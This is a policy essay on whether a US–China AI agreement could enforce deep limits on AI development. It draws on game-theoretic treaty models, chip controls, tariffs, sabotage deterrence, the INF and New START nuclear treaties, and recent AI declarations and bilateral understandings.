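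A more basic difficulty is that the United States can't threaten to withhold chips it already withholds. To use chips as a punishment, it would first have to sell or rent more of them to China as part of the agreement. Renting would give it more control, because a cloud provider could cut off a violator within hours, while the United States can't take back chips that China has already bought. The US government has also been slow to interfere with chips delivered abroad. In guidance summarised by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), it said that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using them for the time being.

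### What the chip controls cost, and whom they hurt

While demand elsewhere is strong, Nvidia can afford a punishment that stops it selling chips to China. It expected the 2025 restrictions on the H20 chip to reduce its revenue by $15 billion, but its revenue in the three months to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, so it now takes in $15 billion in less than two weeks. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, even though it assumed no sales of computing hardware to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

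Data centres in other countries may find it harder to replace Chinese customers. After the remote-access rule, some in Asia began looking for American ones. The greatest harm to the United States has probably been the risk of losing rare earth supplies, which falls on manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

The effect on Chinese developers appears substantial. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with two leading companies. Moonshot AI expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the new restrictions could delay it until 2027.

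Besides the chip rule, American companies' progress in preventing distillation had already delayed Z.AI's model. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. When it works, it weakens the effect of the chip controls, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out. Z.AI has also found ways to manage with less. In November it released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three to four times the size.

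Repeated use may weaken the punishment, because each restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips. Lutnick defended H20 sales in 2025 on the grounds that Chinese developers should become "addicted to the American technology stack". By that logic, the United States has to keep selling chips to have something to withhold. But China soon raised security concerns about the H20, and if it doesn't want the chip, stopping sales would do it little harm.

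### Withholding shared benefits

An agreement might give its members access to shared AI systems or technical knowledge, and a violator could lose that access. The punishing state saves the resources it would have spent on sharing, and it can withhold access in proportion to the breach. If that state later resumes sharing, the violator loses only what it missed in the meantime.

Whether a state would carry out a threat to withhold a benefit depends on what it gets in return for that benefit. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares its discoveries to keep the laggard out of the race. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard starts to race, and both may soon want to restore the deal. The punishment survives renegotiation only if the violator stays out of the race while receiving nothing, which is again penance.

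Some benefits would be unwise to withhold. If the members shared research on how to keep AI under control, cutting off a violator would make its systems more dangerous to everyone. The punisher would have good reason to forgive, just as it would if racing increased a danger to both countries.

### Tariffs

Tariffs are easy to adjust and remove, and they don't make AI more dangerous. They also have domestic supporters, since industries that compete with imports gain from them. The tariffs of 2025 show that the United States and China will impose very high tariffs on each other, but that both will soon negotiate to lower them.

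An American president now has less freedom to impose tariffs quickly. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the law on international economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs. The president can still impose them under a trade law known as Section 232, but only after the Commerce Department has investigated and found that the imports threaten national security. A finding about imports would be an awkward basis for punishing a secret training run.

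*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* cites a study that found little public support for punishing a climate violator by cutting emissions less, but significant support for punishing it through trade or other issues. If the same is true of AI, governments may find tariffs easier to defend at home than resuming dangerous development.

Getting such penalties into the agreement may be the harder task. Countries that doubt whether they will comply tend to oppose strong enforcement, and negotiations usually proceed by consensus. The article therefore suggests that willing countries should adopt the penalties first and bring in reluctant ones later. An agreement between two powers can't start this way, because either side can veto any penalty it expects to suffer.

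### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. States could make this threat without an agreement, but they could also use it to enforce one.

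The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains why rivals might carry out sabotage. A state that builds superintelligence and controls it could threaten its rivals, and a state that loses control of it could endanger everyone. Sabotage reduces both dangers, whereas resuming development can increase them. The threat of sabotage could therefore be credible when the threat to race is not.

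But that is true only for the most serious breaches. Suppose a state rates the harm it would suffer from launching a strike, including the risk of war, at 10, and the harm from falling under a rival's domination at 100. If the strike were certain to work, it would be worthwhile when the rival's project had more than a 10 percent chance of achieving that domination. If the strike worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. A training run slightly above a compute cap would fall far below either threshold, so the state would not strike. Nobody can undo a bombing, and although cyberattacks can be limited to some extent, neither side could be sure how the other would respond.

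Researchers disagree about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range of opinion and other researchers at the low end. They add that a government might attack out of fear of a decisive American advantage, even if that advantage were technically impossible, and might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that states may be unable to see how close a rival is to superintelligence, and so might miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, the danger of mistaken attacks exists whether or not anyone adopts their deterrence proposal, which makes it more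 important that states can check on their rivals.

The possibility of renegotiation also weakens the threat of sabotage. A violator whose project is discovered can offer to dismantle it under inspection. Its rivals would prefer that to a risky attack, so the violator would lose the project but suffer no further punishment. The threat may therefore stop a dangerous project that others have found, but it gives a state little reason not to start one in secret.

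## Does a two-power AI agreement escape the tradeoff?

An AI agreement between the United States and China alone would leave each with only one rival to watch and fear. In the environmental models, having only two parties removes the main obstacle to deep treaties, because Barrett's limit on how many countries can sustain full cooperation may be as low as two but is never lower.

### Why the limit never binds two countries

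Barrett's rule allows at most (*b* + *c*)/*d* countries to cooperate fully, where a cut costs *c* and is worth *b* to a country that pollutes and *d* to one that cuts. In a two-country prisoner's dilemma, polluting while the other country cuts must pay better than cutting too, so *b* > 2*d* − *c*. Adding *c* to both sides and dividing by *d* gives

(*b* + *c*)/*d* > 2

Barrett's 1998 working paper misprints this as "< 2", but its conclusion that two countries can always cooperate fully requires the opposite inequality sign.

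With two countries, the inequality *b* > 2*d* − *c* makes both cheating tempting and punishment credible. With more countries, one can be true without the other. The table uses the game in which a country gives up 4 units of payoff to make a cut and every country, itself included, gains 3.

| Countries | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
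| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| 200 | 596 | 597 | 3 |

A cheater benefits from the cuts of all the other countries, so its payoff grows with their number. When those countries punish it, each benefits only from the cheater's cut, because the rest are punishing too.

This is the "huge qualitative difference" that Barrett sees between two players and three. Barrett calls it "a gross error" to assume that only two countries play such games. Barrett was warning people who expected too much of global treaties, but the same point is encouraging for a two-power agreement.

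Free riding also disappears. If one country stays out, the other has no reason to cut alone, so the country that stayed out has no treaty to benefit from.

Even with only two countries, how deeply a treaty can cut depends on how patient they are. Suppose each country chooses how much to cut, each unit is worth 1 to both of them, and cutting *q* units costs *q*²/2. Without a treaty, each cuts 1 unit and gets 1.5. Under a treaty, each cuts 2 units and gets 2. A country that cheats by cutting only 1 unit gets 2.5 for that period. It then does penance for one period, cutting 2 units while the other country cuts 1, and gets 1. Cheating therefore gains it 0.5 now and loses it 1 in the next period, so the treaty holds if the discount factor δ, the weight a country gives the next period relative to this one, is at least 1/2. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*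 derives the same threshold for groups of two or three. The punishing country gets 2.5 during the penance, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving the cheater, so it has no reason to forgive.

Less patient countries can still sustain a shallower treaty. Each can cut up to 2δ units more than it would alone, so when δ is 0.25, the extra cut is 0.5 units and the total is 1.5. Harstad's condition gives the same limit for two countries that threaten each other with a permanent end to the treaty. So for two equal countries, penance supports as deep a treaty as the harsher threat does, and the punishing country would actually carry out the punishment.

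The case for a deep two-power agreement is therefore sound within the model. But it depends on five assumptions that are all questionable for AI: the two powers care about enough of the harm, no other actor matters, outsiders do not catch up, the two powers are alike, and a period of penance after a violation does not decide the outcome.

### What suits the pair

Two countries that sign an agreement limit themselves only as far as benefits the two of them. In the earlier example with ten equal countries, two signatories would cut 2 units each, because they ignore the benefit to the other eight. The best outcome for all ten requires every country to cut 10 units. Even if both signatories comply fully, their treaty achieves only about 4 percent of the possible gain.

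AI differs from this example because a few states create most of the danger. But two states that control a danger don't necessarily care about everyone it threatens. Suppose only two of the ten countries can make cuts. They would choose to cut 2 units each, although the ten countries together would want them to cut 10 each. Going from 2 to 10 would leave the pair worse off by 64 in total and the other eight better off by 128. The eight could compensate the pair and still gain, but each would prefer that the others pay.

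The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people and roughly two-fifths of its economic output. If they counted only harm to themselves, they would overlook more than half of the damage from a global accident. This omission may matter little for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, since protecting its own people would give each government enough reason to prevent it. The omission matters more for harms that fall mainly outside both countries, such as AI-assisted attacks on countries with weak defences.

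Outsiders might also want less restraint than the pair chooses. A pause would delay new medicines and cheaper services for them too, and they would have no say in it.

### How many AI powers are there?

The United States and China appear to be the only two powers at the AI frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that China trails the United States by about six months, and that everyone else trails both by perhaps a couple of years. These are rough judgements, and the second covers every other developer in the world, including Mistral in France and companies that don't exist yet.

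The answer changes if an agreement sets its limits well below the frontier. At 2025 prices, the chips needed to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year would cost roughly $2.5 million, compared with roughly $2.5 billion for a cap of 10²⁷. Almost any government could afford the first, but far fewer could afford the second. The lower a compute cap is, the more countries it has to bind, so two states could agree to a very low cap and still fail to stop others from exceeding it.

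Published models also help outsiders. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, whose training exceeded the stricter cap, and no agreement can recall them. The United States and China could stop their companies from publishing better models and from selling access that makes distillation possible. Both steps would probably lengthen the outsiders' lag, but the companies would lose customers and influence.

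Other countries also control much of the chip supply. ASML is Dutch, two of the three companies that make fast memory are South Korean, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. To keep chips from outsiders, the two powers would need these suppliers' cooperation, even if the suppliers never built dangerous AI themselves, and the suppliers would lose sales by cooperating.

Some of the models allow three members and others only two. If a third power reached the frontier, a two-power agreement might therefore survive by admitting it, but the founders could not count on that.

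### How long can the leaders hold back?

While the leaders slow down, others can catch up. How long that takes depends on the size of the lead and how much the leaders slow down. Suppose an outsider is two years behind, so that at the leaders' earlier pace it would need two years to reach their current position. The table shows when it catches up.

| Leaders' pace under the agreement | Outsider advances at the leaders' earlier pace | Outsider advances at half that pace |
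|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 2 years | 4 years |
| A quarter of the earlier pace | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| Half | 4 years | Never |
| Three-quarters | 8 years | Never |

Two powers can therefore have a deep agreement for a short time or a shallower one for longer. To make an agreement of a given depth last longer, they have to slow the outsiders down or bring them in. A five-year halt, like the one in Plan A, would keep the leaders ahead of an outsider two years behind only if the outsider advanced at less than 40 percent of the leaders' earlier pace.

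An agreement also weakens early if everyone can foresee its end. Abraham and colleagues note that when both players know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma remain, they defect in all of them. Nothing deters cheating in the last round, so a promise to cooperate in that round cannot deter cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when the two powers don't know the date on which an outsider will end their agreement. Suppose a government has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and sees a 20 percent chance each year that an outsider will end the agreement. Its effective discount factor δ is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is still above the threshold of 1/2. If the chance were 50 percent, δ would be 0.45, and the agreement could no longer sustain full depth with yearly periods.

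### When the two are unequal

In Barrett's model the countries are identical, so the same inequality determines both whether a country wants to cheat and whether its partner will punish it. When countries differ, a state that gains nothing by racing alone will not do so to punish its partner. A treaty can then fail because one member is tempted to race and the other, which is not, won't punish it.

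Abraham and colleagues leave unequal countries to future work, but their payoffs are easy to adapt. As before, the first country to build AGI gets 10, the other gets 2, and both lose 1 if either races. Suppose one country leads. It has a 70 percent chance of being first if both hold back or both race, 90 percent if it races alone, and 60 percent if only the follower races. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

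| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 7.6, 4.4 | 5.8, 4.2 |
| **Leader races** | 8.2, 1.8 | 6.6, 3.4 |

Both powers prefer mutual restraint to a race, but the leader gains 0.6 by cheating. Suppose it cheats and then offers, as penance, to hold back while the follower races alone. The follower would get 4.2 by racing alone and 4.4 by forgiving the leader and returning to mutual restraint. It gains too little from a head start to make the threat of taking one credible, so the leader can cheat without being punished. No other outcome in this game gives the follower more than 4.4, so no punishment would survive renegotiation, even with only two players.

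A fine of chips or technical knowledge could repair this agreement, provided a leader that had cheated would rather hand them over than lose the agreement. The follower would be glad to collect them. Without a fine the leader would accept, the two-player exception protects only agreements between fairly close rivals.

Countries may also differ in how much they value restraint. In the model where countries choose how much to cut, suppose each unit cut is worth 2 to the first country and 1 to the second. Without a treaty, the first cuts 2 units and gets a payoff of 4, while the second cuts 1 unit and gets 2.5. Their combined payoff is highest when each cuts 3 units, but the first then gets 7.5 and the second only 1.5, so the second would refuse. The first could pay the second at least 1 to join, or keep its own cut at 3 units and accept a treaty in which the second cuts no more than about 2.4.

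The United States and China cannot avoid these difficulties by choosing a more similar partner. The leader would lose its advantage under an equal cap, and a freeze would keep the follower behind, so the terms of any deal would favour one of them.

### Keeping penance short

In RAND's model of a race that could end at any moment, a violator accepts penance only if the chance of AGI arriving during that round is at most one third. Two equal powers can meet this condition by keeping the rounds short. If a race had an even chance of producing AGI within a year, a violator would refuse a year of penance but accept three months, over which the chance would be about 16 percent.

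This requires equally fast detection, and the violator has to believe that its rival will stop retaliating on time. Having only two members makes the threat of retaliation credible, but it also means there is no third state that both trust to make sure the retaliation ends.

### The INF Treaty: deep, bilateral and inspected

Arms control between Washington and Moscow is the closest real test of a deep agreement between two rivals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Few treaties have changed their members' behaviour more. By June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty also stopped NATO from deploying another 208 cruise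 missiles it had planned to send to Europe.

The origins of the INF Treaty fit the two-player theory. The Soviet Union deployed the new SS-20 missile in the mid-1970s. In 1979, NATO responded by deciding to deploy American missiles and offering to negotiate, so by the time serious talks began, each side had something to give up and something to threaten with.

Verification was intrusive. Each side inspected the other's missile forces soon after the treaty took effect and monitored factories. Each could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. These rights ended in 2001, after which the two sides relied on satellites.

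Some states that had not negotiated the treaty also destroyed their missiles. Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic did so in the 1990s, Slovakia in 2000 after American pressure, and Bulgaria in 2002 with American money. Two powers can evidently extend a deep agreement to countries that depend on one of them. China depended on neither power and remained free to build the banned missiles.

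In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. American officials later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile one. They said the two kinds of test together had allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile that the treaty prohibited. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

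The punishment was slow. The United States spent five years on diplomacy, economic measures and research into a missile of its own before it withdrew in August 2019. It still had no such missile to deploy, because it had kept to the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) reported that a new cruise missile might be ready 18 months after its first test, and a ballistic missile in no less than five years. A response in kind would therefore have come more than six years after the accusation. Over that period, a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 has a δ of about 0.5, which is barely enough for two countries to sustain full depth.

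The theory also predicts that both sides would want to save the treaty. But the Arms Control Association judges in *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* that neither government made a serious effort to do so after President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. In January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile. The United States rejected the offer because an inspection could not show how far the missile could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it.

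China's absence helps to explain why. Trump cited both Russia's violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit. Russia had similarly complained since the mid-2000s that it could not have weapons that neighbours such as China were building. An agreement between two states is worth less to both when a third does what they have given up, so they have less reason to repair it after a breach.

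But the evidence does not show that China's missiles ended the treaty. The official American explanation, given in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (Esper, 2019), was that the withdrawal was "a direct result" of Russia's violations. Some American analysts thought the United States could counter China with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty never banned. However, a day after the withdrawal, Esper said the United States should deploy land-based missiles in Asia soon.

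The treaty lasted 31 years, a success by most standards, partly because China took decades to build a large missile force. If the next AI developer is only a couple of years behind, a two-power agreement will face the same problem much sooner.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on missiles and bombers, 30 percent fewer than the previous treaty allowed. Its negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, told NPR that the number had been about 12,000 at the height of the Cold War (Arizona Public Radio, 2026). Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, and the two sides sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons.

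The treaty had weakened before it expired, because Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report which found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. That any excess was small suggests that fear of an American response still restrained Russia after the suspension.

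In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied. It wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and respond to China's growing arsenal (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). China refused to take part, arguing that the two larger powers should cut first. Russia said in February 2026 that it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

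Russia's spokesman said in 2025 that the British and French arsenals would eventually have to be part of negotiations. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, Britain has 225 warheads and France 290. Their combined total is about 4 percent of 12,000 warheads but a third of 1,550. Outsiders whose arsenals stay the same size matter more as the two leaders cut deeper, just as outsiders do when AI leaders slow down.

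On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, Trump said that when China was asked to stop building weapons, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000. Unequal arsenals are an obstacle here too, although Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

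There were still no negotiations on limits in any format in December, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial that blames Trump for missed opportunities. The search for a broader treaty has so far left the United States with no treaty at all. It is hard to know whether China's absence was decisive, since Trump had said in January that a deal with Russia alone was possible, and the war in Ukraine had already damaged relations. But China's absence has now weakened the case in Washington for two bilateral treaties, and both times the United States gave up existing limits before it had a broader agreement to replace them.

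### When the escape holds

A two-power AI agreement can set strict limits without broad membership if the two powers are close rivals, well ahead of everyone else, and able to respond to a breach before it gives the violator a decisive lead. The United States and China may meet these conditions for a few years, but they are much less likely to meet them for decades.

The most fragile condition is the two powers' lead over outsiders, because limiting their own development lets outsiders catch up. The two powers could use the time before that happens to bring in the next few developers and the countries that supply chips. The history of the INF Treaty suggests that pressure and money would work on states that depend on one of the two powers, but that an independent third power would be much harder to bring in.

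The two powers could also plan for an outsider catching up. An agreement might require them to relax its limits step by step once an outsider came within, say, a year of the frontier, so that neither power had to leave abruptly. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and New START required three. If the powers were two years ahead of the outsider, either notice period would leave them time to respond. However, if one of them used that period to prepare in secret, it could start the next race ahead of the other.

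For a government that wants a deep agreement, a rival that is too weak can be as much of a problem as one that is too strong. American chip controls aim to preserve a lead over China, but a large enough lead would remove China's ability to punish an American breach, and therefore its reason to trust an American promise. The United States would then have to offer something China could keep if the United States broke the agreement, such as advance payments or chips already delivered.

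## Where do AI agreements made and proposed so far stand on depth and breadth?

No AI agreement between governments so far requires them to give up development they had planned. This holds for both the declarations with dozens of members and the deals between the United States and China. Deep agreements, which would require such sacrifices, exist only as researchers' drafts.

| Agreement | Members | What members must do | Verification | Penalty |
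|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperate on understanding the risks | None | None |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60, including China but not the US or Britain | Support general principles | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Mostly European states, the EU, and others such as Canada and Japan; the US has signed but not ratified | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Members report on themselves | None |
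| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | 2 | Talk, and keep a line open for warnings | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen understandings (November 2026) | 2 | Keep humans involved in major military actions; "minimum guardrails", not defined | None announced | None announced |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025) | Led by the US and China, later everyone | Stop large training runs and some research | Chip tracking, inspections, monitored data centres | Loss of chips, and in the extreme case force |

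### The broad agreements

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the danger together and to meet again. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went slightly further and agreed to work out at what point a model's risks become severe, which is a first step towards any limit. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the agreement.

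The Paris statement of February 2025 had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley and no such thresholds. Its main themes were inclusive and sustainable AI. A year later in New Delhi, close to 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

The texts lost content as the number of signatories grew, which looks like the tradeoff between depth and breadth. But the first text wasn't binding either, so there was little depth to lose. Each host also chose its own themes, and the American government changed just before the Paris summit. Britain and the United States, which both refused to sign in Paris, had nearly opposite complaints. Britain thought the statement offered too little on national security and global governance, while the American vice president warned against too much regulation. No single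 text could have satisfied both, so the problem was the one Gilligan describes, in which states want different things, rather than free riding.

The Council of Europe's convention is the first legally binding AI treaty. It takes effect for the states that ratify it once there are five, including at least three members of the Council. Its parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, and they report to one another on how they do so. The convention exempts national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research and development. Each party may decide whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address them in another way. A company could therefore train a model of any size without its government breaking the treaty. The convention adds little for EU members because the EU's own AI law already requires more.

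The United Nations has the broadest membership but has so far produced institutions rather than limits on AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body covers military AI. Even so, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. Separate UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026, but the talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block one.

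### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as one way to stabilise the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the American side wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

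The US and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 before December, and each meeting produced something on AI. After the first, in Beijing in May, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries would establish shared guardrails for advanced models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson described "constructive exchanges" and an agreement to hold a dialogue between the governments, but did not mention guardrails.

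The September summit in Washington produced the only commitments that both governments have published in nearly the same words. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's version has the same two parts but calls the technology "super intelligence" and sets the next exchange for "by November 2026".

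Neither the U.S. nor China has defined what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

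It is unclear whether American and Chinese officials held a separate AI dialogue in November, or whether the governments count the presidents' summit as the exchange they had promised. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks in September, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did talk about AI there. But in a caption published five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November.

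Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

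The understanding on military AI is more specific, although the details come from Bessent, who described it in two ways in the interview that Lawder and Chiacu reported. In one version, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. These limits are very different, because under the second a general could order an attack and then leave AI systems to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the rule will work.

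On the second reading, the understanding probably has almost no depth. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it's hard to imagine either president wanting software to start a war. On the first reading, the rule would be deep, since both armed forces are developing weapons that can select targets. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a weapon with a human in control can look exactly like one without.

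### Is an incident channel self-enforcing?

A hotline is easy to sustain as long as it only prevents misunderstandings. If an American AI system accidentally attacks Chinese computers, both countries gain when Washington quickly explains that it was an accident. Neither has to be threatened into using the hotline. This is a coordination game, so success in it is little evidence that the two countries could keep a limit on training.

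The channel becomes harder to sustain if each side must report its own failures. Suppose a report lowers the reporting country's payoff by 1, because it reveals a weakness, and raises the other country's payoff by 3, because that country can avoid the same mistake. The payoffs are then the same as in the two-country pollution game, so a duty to report needs enforcement even though the channel does not.

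Enforcement depends on whether hidden incidents are discovered. Suppose each country has one incident per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If discovering a hidden incident ended all reporting forever, each side would need to discover only about 6 percent of what the other hid. But both would rather restart than lose the arrangement. With one period of penance instead, hiding gains 1 and, if discovered, costs 3 a period later, so each side would have to discover about 37 percent of hidden incidents.

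Some people close to the Chinese negotiators seem to have seen this problem. The fullest public account of the planned agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do about a side that fails to report. Agreeing on a response to a failure to report would give the channel its first penalty. American officials have described their aims less specifically. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

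Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. A shared minimum for testing would be the first obligation on AI companies, but it would still be shallow if it only required tests that the leading companies already run.

### Why are the two-power deals so shallow?

An agreement with two members should be the easiest kind to make deep, so the tradeoff between depth and breadth can't explain why the deals between the United States and China are both narrow and shallow. The deals don't disprove the tradeoff either, because the models set only an upper limit on how deep an agreement with a given number of members can be. The two countries have stayed far below that limit, so something else must be holding them back.

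The simplest explanation is that the governments don't want restraint. In RAND's model, mutual restraint is worth *c*, the harm from a race, to each country. A government that puts *c* near zero has almost nothing to gain from an agreement, so even a minor burden of inspection would be reason enough to refuse one. Much of the public pressure for restraint has come from outside the governments. During September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese state-backed media treated them as scaremongering that would help the United States. Both governments have since softened their tone. But when each suspects that the other would benefit more from a pause, it can see a proposal to pause as an attempt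 to get ahead.

A second explanation is the American lead. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of building AGI first if the race continues, but an agreement with equal limits would give each side an equal chance. With payoffs of 10 for coming first and 2 for coming second, the leader gets 7.6 − *c* by racing and 6 under the agreement, so it prefers the agreement only if *c* is above 1.6. The follower gets 4.4 − *c* by racing and 6 under the agreement, so it prefers the agreement however small the danger.

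That fits what the two governments have said. Xi has repeatedly asked for cooperation on AI, while Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason. The fit is imperfect, because China has not proposed to stop its own developers either, and it can call for cooperation without giving anything up.

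A third explanation is that the powers may want more but have to begin with something small. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree on their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons until 1972. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the September summit's working-level channels as an effort to make stability more durable. One Chinese expert on AI policy has called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended starting with technical exchanges and joint exercises.

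If this explanation is right, the definitions and reporting duties should become more exact from one meeting to the next. So far they haven't. The guardrails reported in May were still undefined in November. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the talks, saying after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that Bessent's speech before Shenzhen contained no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which will be another chance to see whether the talks lead to anything further.

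Lack of interest seems the best explanation for the American side. An accident, or stronger evidence that one is likely, might persuade a government that sees little danger, but better verification would not.

### A club that leaves China out

Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with a group of partners, nine by the count of a journalist who asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it on 16 November (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles. The United States had begun a similar effort, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI requires. Its partners include Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

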